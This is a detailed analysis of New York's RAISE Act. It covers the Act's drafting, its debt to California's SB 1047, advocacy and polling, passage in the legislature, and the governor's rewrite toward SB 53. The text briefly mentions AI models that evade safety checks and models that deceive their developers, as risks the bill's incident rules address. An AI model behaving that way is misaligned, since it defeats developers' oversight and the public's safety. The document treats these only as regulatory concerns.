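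Supporters of the bill disagreed about how much the amendments mattered. thezvi saw the passed version as mainly a transparency bill that was "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing costs on companies, and he supported it strongly while calling it insufficient. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI catastrophe write, expressed more disappointment. The writer had first read an earlier draft, which included the audit and other provisions later removed, and thought that keeping that draft from being reduced to SB 53 would have been a much clearer win.

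### Who wrote the words

Bores was the principal author. He uses the first person when he describes writing the drafts, and the first print of the bill carries only his name. Two months before he introduced it, MIT Technology Review reported on the draft as his. Gounardes sponsored the Senate version, which came later, and called the bill "my RAISE Act" when it passed the Senate. But the published accounts of the drafting are all about Bores. Gounardes carried the bill through the Senate, while most of its content probably came from Bores.

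Bores copied a good deal of California's SB 1047, and safety organisations' influence on the RAISE Act's text is easiest to see there. SB 1047's formal sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research group that warns of extinction from AI, and Encode, a group founded by students. They helped to bring national attention to a bill with safety plans, audits and a deployment prohibition.

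It is less clear whether safety groups also edited the New York drafts directly. In the interviews with Tech Brew and Transformer, Bores mentions edits from companies and support from academics, but no edits from safety groups. This is weak evidence that they made none, because he was defending the bill against the charge that it would hurt industry and so had more reason to mention the companies' edits. The late cuts to audits and whistleblower protection show that people who wanted a stronger bill did not control the text, though they may have accepted the cuts to get it passed.

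Bores had the training to adapt California's SB 1047 by himself, and its text was public, so he would probably have produced a similar first draft without the advocates. If New York groups made a large difference, it was more likely in getting the bill passed than in writing it.

### Whether Bores would have written the bill without SB 1047

There are some reasons to think he would. The White House commitments that he accused companies of neglecting came in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. He understood the technology, was already writing other AI bills and had concluded that Congress would not act. If his date for the first draft is right, he started before the veto, so he wasn't simply trying to revive California's failed bill.

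The RAISE Act's text suggests that its drafters borrowed from California's SB 1047. Both bills include a $100 million cost test. Two legislators working separately might both have exempted cheaper models, but they would be unlikely to choose the same figure and combine it with the same computing threshold, outside audits and a focus on mass casualties. The shared threshold of 10^26 operations is weaker evidence on its own, because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the same number. Bores doesn't claim to have worked separately. He told MIT Technology Review how closely he had studied the reaction to SB 1047, and Wiener told the magazine that he was happy to see his failed bill inspiring others.

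His complaint that companies promise to test their models but fail to do so also doesn't fully explain the bill he wrote. The obvious remedy would be a law making them publish their tests and keep their promises. Such a law need not define critical harm as 100 deaths or forbid the release of any model. Those parts came from people who had spent years thinking about AI catastrophe, and SB 1047 had already put them into legal language.

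Without SB 1047, Bores would probably still have introduced a bill about AI companies' safety practices, in 2025 or soon after. There is perhaps an even chance that it would have focused on catastrophic risk, and it would more likely have been a disclosure law than one with a deployment prohibition. That estimate assumes that the groups behind SB 1047 still existed. With no California bill to work on, they would have looked for a legislator elsewhere, and Bores would have been an obvious choice because he had a degree in machine learning and served in the state with the country's third-largest economy. Without the groups as well as the bill, the odds would be a good deal lower.

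SB 1047's defeat may also have mattered as much as its text. MIT Technology Review judged that Newsom's veto had effectively killed regulation of frontier models in the United States, which left room for another state to act. If Newsom had signed the bill, Bores would still have had his August draft but much less reason to pursue it, because California would already have been regulating the same companies.

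## Who supported the bill and how it passed the legislature

The RAISE Act passed both houses on 12 June 2025 with the votes of almost every Democrat and about two thirds of the Republicans who voted. AI safety groups, a technology-accountability group, some unions and some investors had campaigned for it. But bills often pass in Albany by such margins without a campaign, so the votes are weak evidence that the campaign mattered.

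### The supporters and their reasons

Encode, which had sponsored both California bills, was the most visible AI safety group behind the RAISE Act. Zeff (2025) reported in the TechCrunch article *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* that Encode's Nathan Calvin had worked on both the RAISE Act and SB 1047. This makes him the clearest personal link between the two campaigns, though "worked on" could mean anything from drafting to lobbying. When the bill passed, Encode's head of public policy, Adam Billen, compared AI with social media, which lawmakers had left alone for too long. He told IAPP that the legislature had chosen to act on AI harms "rather than waiting until they're already here".

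Other people in the movement acted on their own, mostly after the vote. The post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* gave New Yorkers the governor's contact details and asked them to stop her from cutting the bill down to match SB 53.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Yoshua Bengio also championed the bill, according to Zeff. They are two of the best-known scientists in the field, and their support probably helped the sponsors persuade legislators without technical training that the danger was real. In his statement on the day of the vote, published by the New York State Senate, Gounardes relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, and quoted its warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI".

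The Tech Oversight Project has a different aim, to hold large technology companies to account. It wrote that it had backed the bill throughout the year's session (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). However, the two actions it listed, a coalition letter and a parents' letter organised with the group ParentsTogether, date from November and December, well after the legislature had voted.

Transformer also counted unnamed labour groups, startups and investors among the supporters. Their motives are easy to guess. A New York State Senate document from the spring, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, lists the RAISE Act beside an antitrust bill, a bill requiring businesses to assess how their use of AI affects workers, and one aimed at film productions that replace employees with AI. Some senators evidently saw these bills as one programme for restraining technology companies. Startups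 and investors were useful allies because opponents of the RAISE Act were telling voters that it would destroy startup jobs.

The supporters' money is much harder to trace than the opponents'. Transformer found in state disclosure records that one industry-backed group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, but it gave no figure for the bill's supporters. The Tech Oversight Project named the wealthy backers of a super PAC opposed to the bill but did not identify its own donors. The clearest sign that anyone paid to promote the bill before the vote is a poll published as a paid article three days earlier.

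### Whether other groups would have proposed such a bill

Groups outside the safety movement supported the bill, though catastrophic risk was not their main concern. In their letter to Hochul, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published, the parents gave three examples of a "catastrophic failure mode" that would oblige a company to hold back a model. Two, help with bioweapons and evasion of safety checks, matched the bill's scope fairly well. The third was a model that "encourages self-harm in minors". A chatbot that drove one child to suicide would have fallen far short of the 100 deaths or serious injuries in the bill's definition of critical harm.

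Some of the parents had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. If they had written their own bill, it would surely have been about children and chatbots. Unions would probably have focused on jobs first.

The same difference in priorities led the AI Now Institute to object that a bill limited to catastrophes overlooked the harm AI was already doing. But Kate Brennan of the institute told MIT Technology Review that it was "broadly supportive of any efforts to hold large models accountable".

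Bores replied that the bill was deliberately aimed at models "on the edge of what we can build and what we understand", and he had worked on other bills about present harms. This answers the charge that he did not care about present harms, but not the more practical worry that legislators have limited time and might feel they had dealt with AI once they passed one famous bill.

The 2025 session gives that worry some support. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, had a bill against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs or education. It would have required regular independent audits and let people ask for a human to review a decision. According to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*, it passed the Senate on the same day as the RAISE Act, went to the Assembly's Rules Committee and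 never reached a vote.

The RAISE Act did not necessarily take its place, though. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) notes that bills on algorithmic discrimination put duties on any organisation that uses AI tools. That gives banks, hospitals and employers a reason to object. The RAISE Act applied to only a handful of companies, most of them based in California, and the narrow focus that Brennan criticised probably made it easier to pass. MultiState also counted four other AI-related bills that passed that session, so work on catastrophic risk did not keep the legislature from considering other AI issues.

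Parents' groups, unions and AI Now were therefore unlikely to have proposed a bill about mass casualties in New York. Once a sponsor had introduced one, these groups could add support, especially from parents, that safety groups could not easily find elsewhere.

### From committee to the floor

Bills in New York normally go through a subject committee, and often through others that review penalties or costs, before leaders put them on the floor calendar. Open States, which copies its data from the legislature's own, records the RAISE Act's route in *S 6953* (2025) for the Senate bill and on a matching page (2025) for the Assembly bill.

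| Date in 2025 | Assembly | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Bill goes to Science and Technology | |
| 27 March | | Bill goes to Internet and Technology |
| 16 May | Bores amends it | |
| 29 May | Science and Technology approves it and sends it to Codes | |
| 3 June | | Gounardes amends it |
| 9 June | Second amendment | Second amendment |
| 11 June | Bill moves from Codes to Ways and Means | |
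| 12 June | Ways and Means sends it to Rules, and the Assembly passes the Senate's identical text | Bill moves from Internet and Technology to Rules, and the Senate passes it |

The Senate's technology committee held the bill for eleven weeks and never formally approved it. On the last day, the Senate discharged the bill from that committee and sent it to the Rules Committee. The Assembly's Codes Committee, which reviews bills that impose penalties, did not approve it either. In both houses, somebody with authority over the calendar wanted the bill to move.

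The official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), shows that the RAISE Act left the Rules Committee with little ceremony. Andrea Stewart-Cousins, the majority leader, reported it in a batch of 89 bills, all of which went directly to the last stage before a vote. The clerk read out the list, and senators accepted it by voice vote. The RAISE Act was 24th, between two property tax bills, and Gonzalez's discrimination bill was second.

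The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. According to thezvi, Assembly Democrats voted 95 to 0 in favour and Republicans voted 24 to 22 in favour. In the Senate, all 21 Republicans who voted supported the bill, and the only vote against came from a Democrat.

A 58-to-1 vote was ordinary for the Senate that day. The New York State Senate transcript records the same result on a bill about state insurance law and on several others, and many bills passed with no votes against. Votes on contested bills were much closer. A bill to end free gas hookups for new customers passed 34 to 25, after long speeches and with some Democrats opposed.

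Senator Mark Walczyk, a Republican, pressed Gounardes on whether his bill to label AI-generated images and video would discourage AI businesses from coming to New York. The industry was making much the same argument against the RAISE Act, which sounded more threatening to it than the labeling bill.

The Assembly's vote is more informative because almost half of its Republicans opposed the bill. But Democrats held enough seats to pass it alone, so lobbying individual Republicans could strengthen the bill's reputation as bipartisan but could not determine whether it passed.

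### The poll showing 84 per cent support

Supporters often cited a poll in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed the bill and 8 per cent opposed it. Matthew Shelter, who runs the firm Beacon Research, published the figures in *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025), an article that ran as "sponsored content" on the political news site Empire Report on 9 June. The firm interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May and gave a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Shelter did not name the client who paid for the survey.

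He also didn't print the question. He described the bill as requiring companies to test their most advanced systems before release for catastrophic risks "like disruptions to our power grid or automated criminal activity". If the tests found serious threats, companies would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the attorney general. If respondents heard a description like this one, they heard the case for the bill and nothing about its drawbacks. Few voters could have known anything else about the bill, so the wording must have strongly affected the answers.

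Supporters outnumbered opponents by more than ten to one in the New York poll, a wider margin than in polls on California's SB 1047. *New Poll*, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found 59 per cent of California voters for that bill and 20 per cent against. After critics complained about its earlier questions, AIPI wrote a new survey with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and included arguments from both sides. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents by two and a half to one in that survey.

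In MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), 59 per cent of respondents chose government oversight of risky AI models when offered an alternative. All of these surveys found majority support, but they cover different states, years and bills, so the gap of about 25 points is only a rough guide to the effect of one-sided wording.

Shelter's subgroup figures also fit poorly with his total of 84 per cent. He reported support of 90 per cent among white voters, 97 per cent among Black voters and 79 per cent among Hispanic voters. If white voters made up 60 per cent of the sample and Black voters 15 per cent, everybody else would have to average about 62 per cent for the total to be 84. Since Hispanic voters were at 79, support among the remaining voters would have to be much lower than in any group he listed. That is possible, but an error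 in the subgroup figures is at least as likely.

The poll may still have been useful to the campaign, because it was really aimed at legislators. Shelter had long worked for the committee that runs the Assembly Democrats' election campaigns, and he pointed out that 64 per cent of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who backed the bill. Only 4 per cent would be less likely. He also told legislators that they would "be rewarded for it".

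Others soon repeated the 84 per cent figure without its context. The petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* copies Shelter's description of the bill almost word for word and claims that 84 per cent of New Yorkers support the bill's "goals". Transformer reported in October that 84 per cent backed the legislation itself.

### Whether the advocates secured passage

New York's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, many of them in the final week. Most bills never reach the floor, but nearly all that do pass, because leaders seldom call a vote they expect to lose. The difficult step for the RAISE Act was therefore getting onto the calendar in both houses, and its lopsided votes don't show that it was bound to succeed. Gonzalez's bill got onto the Senate's calendar but not the Assembly's.

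If the advocates secured passage, there should be evidence that they influenced the members who controlled it. The best candidate is the poll, which came out on 9 June, while the bill was still in the Assembly's Codes Committee, and was by a pollster whom Assembly Democrats knew well. Two days later the bill moved to Ways and Means. But bills move quickly in the last week of any session, and neither the leaders nor the sponsors have said that the poll influenced them.

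The list of co-sponsors may also reflect advocates' influence. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*, which dates from before the May amendment, lists 17 members besides Bores. The final total was 48 sponsors, according to Open States. Groups such as Encode often recruit co-sponsors and may have persuaded the roughly 30 members who joined later, but Bores could also have asked his colleagues himself. Members have little to lose by co-sponsoring a popular Democratic bill, so the increase is only weak evidence for either explanation.

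There is better evidence that the sponsors already had support. In January 2025, before Bores had published the bill, the Republican assemblyman Edward Ra told MIT Technology Review that he had no general problem with requiring safety plans. Businesses should behave well, he said, but lawmakers sometimes need to spell out what that means. Ra led a caucus of younger legislators together with Bores, so his openness probably came more from their working relationship than from any campaign.

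Gounardes had already passed his child-safety law despite opposition from social media companies' lobbyists, and he had several other bills moving through the Senate on the day of the vote. BillTrack50 lists 17 sponsors of the Senate bill, including two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo.

The legislature also had reasons to act that no New York group had created. Congress was considering its ban on state AI laws, which gave Democrats in Albany a reason to pass something while they could. The industry's advertising against the bill began only in June, and much of it ran after the vote. The late amendments had also removed the audits that business groups disliked most. SB 1047 had passed California's legislature by huge margins too, so a bill of this kind could evidently appeal to legislators who gave it only brief attention. (Safety groups campaigned there as well, so California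 can't show how the bill would have done without them.)

The sponsors would probably have got the bill through the legislature without organised safety groups working in New York. A two in three chance of passage in the 2025 session seems a fair estimate. It is not higher because the groups may have influenced leaders in private meetings that left no public trace, and because a technical bill with no campaign behind it could well have waited another year. Individual scientists such as Hinton and Bengio would presumably still have endorsed the bill, which is partly why the estimate is above even.

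### The letters to the governor

Supporters campaigned most publicly after the legislature had passed the bill, when they urged Hochul to sign it unchanged. On 17 November, three weeks before the bill reached her, the Tech Oversight Project and its allies sent a joint letter. They argued that New York could now adopt the protections that governments had failed to put in place when social media was new.

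The bill reached Hochul on 9 December. Two days later, reporters revealed that she wanted to replace its text with California's. The parents' letter followed on 12 December with more than 150 signatures, and Field's *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* (2025) covered it in The Verge the same day. On 14 December the Buffalo News ran an opinion piece in which Matthew Steves and Kate Francke asked Hochul to hold AI companies to the kind of accountability that students face. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2025) collected these efforts under a headline urging Hochul not to water the bill down.

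She signed it four days later, on the condition that the legislature replace most of the text. The campaign's main demand had failed.

The letters might have prevented something worse, but a veto was already unlikely. In October, insiders told Transformer that they did not expect one, especially since Newsom had signed SB 53. They worried instead that Hochul would weaken the bill, as she later did.

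The parents' letter also matches the final terms poorly. The sponsors' main gains over California's law were the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the new oversight office. The parents did not mention a deadline, and they praised the bill because it "does not create a new bureaucracy". They also said that the bill, like SB 53, relied on transparency rather than detailed rules, which was a weak argument against the governor's proposal to sign SB 53's text instead. If the letter had determined the outcome, the ban on releasing dangerous models, which the parents called crucial, would have been the provision most likely to survive.

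The day after the signing, the Tech Oversight Project credited parents with helping to push the bill's protections "over the finish line". It did not mention that the release ban was being removed, although five days earlier it had warned against this kind of change. The sponsors' announcement, from the New York State Senate, credits no outside group, but politicians like to claim victories for themselves, so that omission proves little. The letters may still have given the sponsors some general leverage by reminding Hochul that parents as well as AI researchers would notice if she gave the legislature nothing in return for its bill.

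## How Governor Hochul rewrote the bill in December 2025

On 9 December 2025 Governor Hochul sent the legislature a copy of the RAISE Act with the whole text crossed out and California's SB 53 in its place. Ten days later she signed the bill on terms that kept most of California's wording. The sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting deadline and a few stricter phrases but lost the ban on releasing dangerous models. Technology companies, investors and trade groups had spent six months asking her to veto the bill or change it.

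### The industry's campaign from June to December

The loudest opponent was the American Innovators Network, a coalition of young AI companies and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. It began its campaign while the bill was still before the legislature. According to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*, it planned to spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills.

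By October, Transformer had traced some of the spending by the group with more than $250,000 in lobbying contracts. One contract, with the firm J Strategies, set out plans for "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting New Yorkers for online petitions and social media campaigns. The group also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times, and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads, some of which supplied a form letter to the governor. Voters then received text messages. Gounardes later told San Francisco Public Press (2026), a local news organisation, that the ads and texts claimed his bill "will destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

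Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, also asked Hochul for a veto. The Chamber wrote to her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported on 12 November that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, having failed to stop the bill in the legislature, were pressing her to reject it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

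The AI Alliance, whose members include technology companies and universities, bought advertisements late in the year. Hayden Field estimated from Meta's public ad library, in The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025), that the Alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 in about a month and may have reached more than two million people. The universities' leaders may not have approved the campaign or even known of it. The universities had little at stake, since the bill exempted academic research.

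Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, took a softer line. People close to the talks told the journalist Issie Lapowsky that the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). In public it called for a law closer to California's, and its president, Julie Samuels, argued that matching SB 53 would "help create a de facto national standard" (Fox News, *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely scales back AI safety legislation*).

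When Hochul signed the bill, its sponsors said in a press release that their opponents had spent "millions". Reporters traced a few hundred thousand dollars of spending to the bill. The total reaches millions only if it includes the big companies' lobbying on other bills, or the money that a super PAC was starting to spend against Bores's campaign for Congress. But the traced money bought a great deal of advertising about a state bill that few voters had heard of.

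### The objections and the sponsors' replies

The most developed objection concerned open-source models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The AI Alliance argued on its campaign page that developers cannot foresee or control what people do with downloaded copies. Yet the bill would forbid developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and require them to report misuse within 72 hours. The Alliance thought this would keep frontier open-source models out of New York.

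Part of the argument was based on a misreading of the June text. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident or had enough information to reasonably believe one had happened, and the bill did not require it to monitor everyone who had downloaded the model. The June amendments had also narrowed the developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model.

The objection is strongest against the release ban. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters or withdraw the model after a problem appears, but a company that has published the weights can do neither. If tests showed that the model could help to make a weapon once someone removed its safeguards, the developer's only lawful choice might be to keep the weights private. The ban would therefore have restricted open-source developers more than others. Supporters of the bill could reply that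 a ban matters most in this case.

The Alliance's other claims were less careful. It said the bill covered developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model, but the New York State Senate's text of the passed bill also required total spending of more than $100 million. It said there was no exception for research and development, although the bill's definition of "deploy" left out training, developing and evaluating a model. It was right that the bill had no exception for internal use. In the June text, "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, so the ban would have stopped a company from using a dangerous model internally.

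The complaint about vagueness was more damaging. The June bill required "reasonable" protections and "appropriate" safeguards, and forbade "unreasonable" risk, without defining any of these terms. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable", a problem the bill shared with many laws. Courts have long applied such words to drivers and doctors but almost never to frontier AI, so a developer could not have known in advance how much testing was enough. Supporters might answer that the attorney general would have had to persuade a court before any company paid a fine.

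Some critics worried about small companies, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that the bill's breadth could be a risk to them. Gounardes told TechCrunch, in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, that this "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. They may have meant different things by "small", since a developer with few staff and no sales could still have spent $100 million on computing, and the June text would have covered it. Safe Superintelligence, the startup run by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was thought to be such a company. The American Innovators Network warned that teachers and students might face legal trouble, which had no basis in the RAISE Act, though the network was also attacking other bills in the same memo.

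Bores responded to the network's launch by attacking Andreessen Horowitz over a hiring decision unrelated to the bill. When the industry complained that each state would write its own rules, he and Gounardes largely agreed that a federal standard would be better. But Congress was not passing one, and Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists".

### The governor's proposal

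In October, Transformer's sources expected talks with the governor to start within weeks, but her proposal did not come until 9 December. Most of the reporters who described it relied on anonymous critics who had seen it. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) is better evidence because its reporter saw the proposed changes and confirmed that they closely followed SB 53 and removed provisions the industry opposed.

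Hochul's draft applied the main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California's law does. It dropped the release ban and the clause on distilled models, and it capped fines at $1 million. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and in most cases an incident would count only after someone had been hurt.

One of Lapowsky's sources probably exaggerated in complaining that without the distillation clause the state had "let China off the hook", since DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had reportedly trained models by distillation. The June text covered a company only if its final training runs for frontier models had cost more than $100 million in total, and DeepSeek, known for cheap training, might never have reached that figure. The revenue test probably mattered more, because it exempted any developer, Chinese or American, that had built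 a powerful model but was not yet selling much.

According to City & State, Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer, and the legislators could not accept such a weak bill. Lapowsky's source described the message as "Take it or leave it". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened a veto if the legislature refused.

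Sponsors usually give in to a veto threat, but this reduced bill would have added unusually little. California's SB 53 already applied to the large developers wherever their customers lived, so copying it would mainly let New York's attorney general punish them too. One source told Lapowsky that there was little difference between signing the proposal and a veto. The sponsors therefore had less to lose than most by holding out. But a veto would have left Hochul rejecting a kind of law that the governor of California, where most AI companies are based, had just signed.

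The two sides settled in the following week. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* quotes a statement in which Bores credited talks among himself, Gounardes and Hochul. City & State gives more of the credit to legislative leaders. Neither account mentions an AI safety group in the negotiations, which were private.

### What each side gave up

The table compares the June bill, California's law, Hochul's opening proposal and the final law. The column for Hochul's proposal is based on press accounts of the draft. "Not reported" marks points that are unclear from those accounts.

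| | Passed bill | SB 53 | Governor's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, including some distilled models | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Deployment prohibition | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 15 days, or sooner if death is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
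| What counts as an incident | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm, such as theft of weights | Mostly events that have already hurt someone | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| When the clock starts | On reasonable belief | When an incident has definitely happened | Same as SB 53 | On reasonable belief |
| Wording of the safety plan | "Reasonable" protections, with testing described "in detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject | Same as SB 53 | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
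| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | California's Office of Emergency Services | Not reported | DFS office |
| Power to make further rules | No | No broad power | Not reported | Yes |
| Disclosure statements and fees | No | No | Not reported | Yes |

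The "reasonable belief" rule is the clearest sign that the sponsors changed the governor's text. Under the final law, the reporting deadline starts to run when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The same words appear in the June bill, but neither SB 53 nor Hochul's proposal had such a rule. Her lawyers are unlikely to have reproduced the whole clause by accident.

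The changes to the safety plan requirements affect enforcement. Under SB 53's wording, a company might describe its "approach" to protecting model weights by writing that it follows industry practice. Under New York's wording, it has to explain in detail how it protects them. A large developer can be fined if its published plan falls short of the Act, and officials will find it easier to show that an explanation lacks detail than that an approach is poor. Much will still depend on whether anyone reads the plans closely. Developers also choose their own methods and danger thresholds, as they do in California.

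It is harder to tell who asked for the DFS office. Gounardes listed it among the sponsors' gains, and it has a general power to make rules, which California's agency lacks. According to MultiState, these rules may include "additional reporting or publication requirements". But the June bill had no such office. It sent reports to the attorney general, whom voters elect separately, and to the state's homeland security division. The final law sends them to DFS, whose head the governor appoints. MultiState found that neither earlier text included the fees that pay for the office. Hochul may well have wanted the office as much as Gounardes did. Berman and Oberfield's report that the sponsors had hoped to give the department broader authority partly fits this reading.

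New York ended up with weaker whistleblower protections than California. The sponsors had removed the bill's whistleblower section in June, and Bores said his office believed the state's Labor Law already covered most of the conduct involved. MultiState's analyst noted that most of the major developers are in California, where SB 53's protections apply.

### The approval memorandum

Hochul gave her official reason in Approval Memorandum 76, dated 19 December. She wrote that the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications", which included safety frameworks with standardised criteria, the 72-hour deadline and the new office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reprints the passage.

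The stated reason explains some of the rewrite. The June bill required developers to reduce risk to a reasonable level, while the final law requires them to publish a document covering ten listed subjects, which is easier to check. But the stated reason cannot explain the lower fines, since a $30 million fine is as clear as a $3 million one. It also cannot explain the switch from a test based on computing costs to one based on revenue, since the two are about equally precise. Hochul could also have made the release ban more specific, for example by limiting it to models that had failed a named test, but there is no report that she tried.

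One of her "clarifications" was that if someone else had modified an open-source developer's model before an incident, the developer's report could describe the limits of what it knew. Berman and Oberfield thought this mattered because it would let companies separate their own conduct from other people's. The reporting section in the New York State Senate's text of the final law has no such sentence, although it does let a developer file an amended report when it learns more. The omission may not matter much, because nothing stops a company from admitting in a report that it does not know something.

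Until the amending bill appeared in January, people had to piece together the terms of the December agreement, and some early summaries mixed them with terms from the June bill. DWT's comparison, for example, paired the June bill's $100 million spending test with the fines agreed in December.

### The two deadlines in an invented case

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a company covered by both states' laws discovers that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. The company's tests have shown that the model, with its safeguards removed, can break into hospital and power-grid systems without human help. Nothing more happens until noon on Wednesday 10 March, when police tell the company that an attack has shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient has died. The evidence suggests that the attackers used the stolen model. The attack is over, and on Friday 19 March the company's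 investigators confirm that the attackers used the model.

Under the June bill, the company would have had to report the theft itself to the state, because it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The report would have been due by Thursday 4 March, six days before the attack.

Under the final law, the theft is not a reportable incident until it results in death or injury. The reporting period starts on 10 March, when the company has good reason to believe this has happened, and the report is due by noon on Saturday 13 March.

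Under SB 53, and under Hochul's original proposal, the company could wait until the investigators had confirmed the connection, and would then have 15 days, until 3 April, to report the incident. If California's officials decided that the company had discovered the incident on 10 March, the report would be due on 25 March. If the attack were still endangering patients, the company would have to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours in either state.

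The sponsors kept a deadline that would bring the report forward by between 12 days and three weeks, but they lost a definition that would have required it before anyone died. Gounardes's office had written the clause on stolen weights to cover exactly this case because it considered such a theft enough of a red flag by itself, his spokesman told San Francisco Public Press. By the news organisation's count, Hochul's side undid the clause by copying just 12 lines from California's law. The Public Press described the new rule as applying only after harm has occurred, which is nearly right. The only clear exception is the clause on models that deceive their developers.

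### Why Hochul chose California's text

In public, Hochul most often gave consistency with California as her reason. In the press release on the signing, she called the Act "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The release and the memorandum each offer an explanation for the change, though neither explains why she rejected particular provisions. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) is therefore too strong in stating that she had given no public explanation. Consistency explains the wholesale copying better than it explains the final terms, because the 72-hour deadline and the power to make new rules both move New York away from California.

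There is good evidence of industry pressure and reasonable evidence that it worked. The draft removed provisions that trade groups had attacked for months. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations, and Axios reported that technology lobbyists had secured changes bringing the bill closer to SB 53. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". But the groups that wanted a veto did not get one, and Lapowsky's sources thought the draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked. That suggests Hochul's office took SB 53 whole because it was ready to use, rather than working through the association's list of complaints.

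These two explanations are hard to separate, because much of the industry had asked for a uniform rule. They could be told apart if Hochul had had to choose between uniformity and what the industry wanted. The closest case is the fee, which SB 53 does not have and large developers presumably did not want. She accepted it, or perhaps proposed it, so she was willing to go against the companies when the cost to them was modest.

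The evidence about donors shows only that both sides had access to Hochul. David Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had recently held fundraisers for her. On the other side, Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser on 3 October, attended by AI experts and engineers, that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. It was the only one of these events with a published total. If donations had decided the outcome, that sum should have helped the sponsors too. Dayen's sources suspected that she had delayed the bill to collect donations from both sides, which would explain the delay but not the outcome. Her spokeswoman said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

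Bores believed the super PAC's attacks on him were also meant to frighten the governor, and one of Lapowsky's sources had the same "gut reaction". The first attack ad appeared in the week of the proposal, but nobody in Hochul's office has said it influenced her, and a complete replacement text was probably being prepared before the ad ran.

President Trump's executive order against state AI laws is the weakest explanation for Hochul's rewrite. He signed it on 11 December, two days after she sent her proposal. She could have seen it coming, because he had announced it earlier that week and a draft had leaked. But according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the leaked draft named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome state law, so a governor who wanted to avoid being targeted by the order had little reason to copy that law. If the order affected her at all, it probably made signing more attractive.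 Her office was already presenting New York as a leader "in the absence of federal leadership", and Berman and Oberfield read the signature as an act of defiance.

The simplest explanation that fits the evidence is that Hochul wanted to sign an AI safety law without a long fight with the industry, and California's SB 53 let her do that. Phillips-Robins and Singer similarly suggest that she saw California's framework as less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

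### What SB 53 changed for New York

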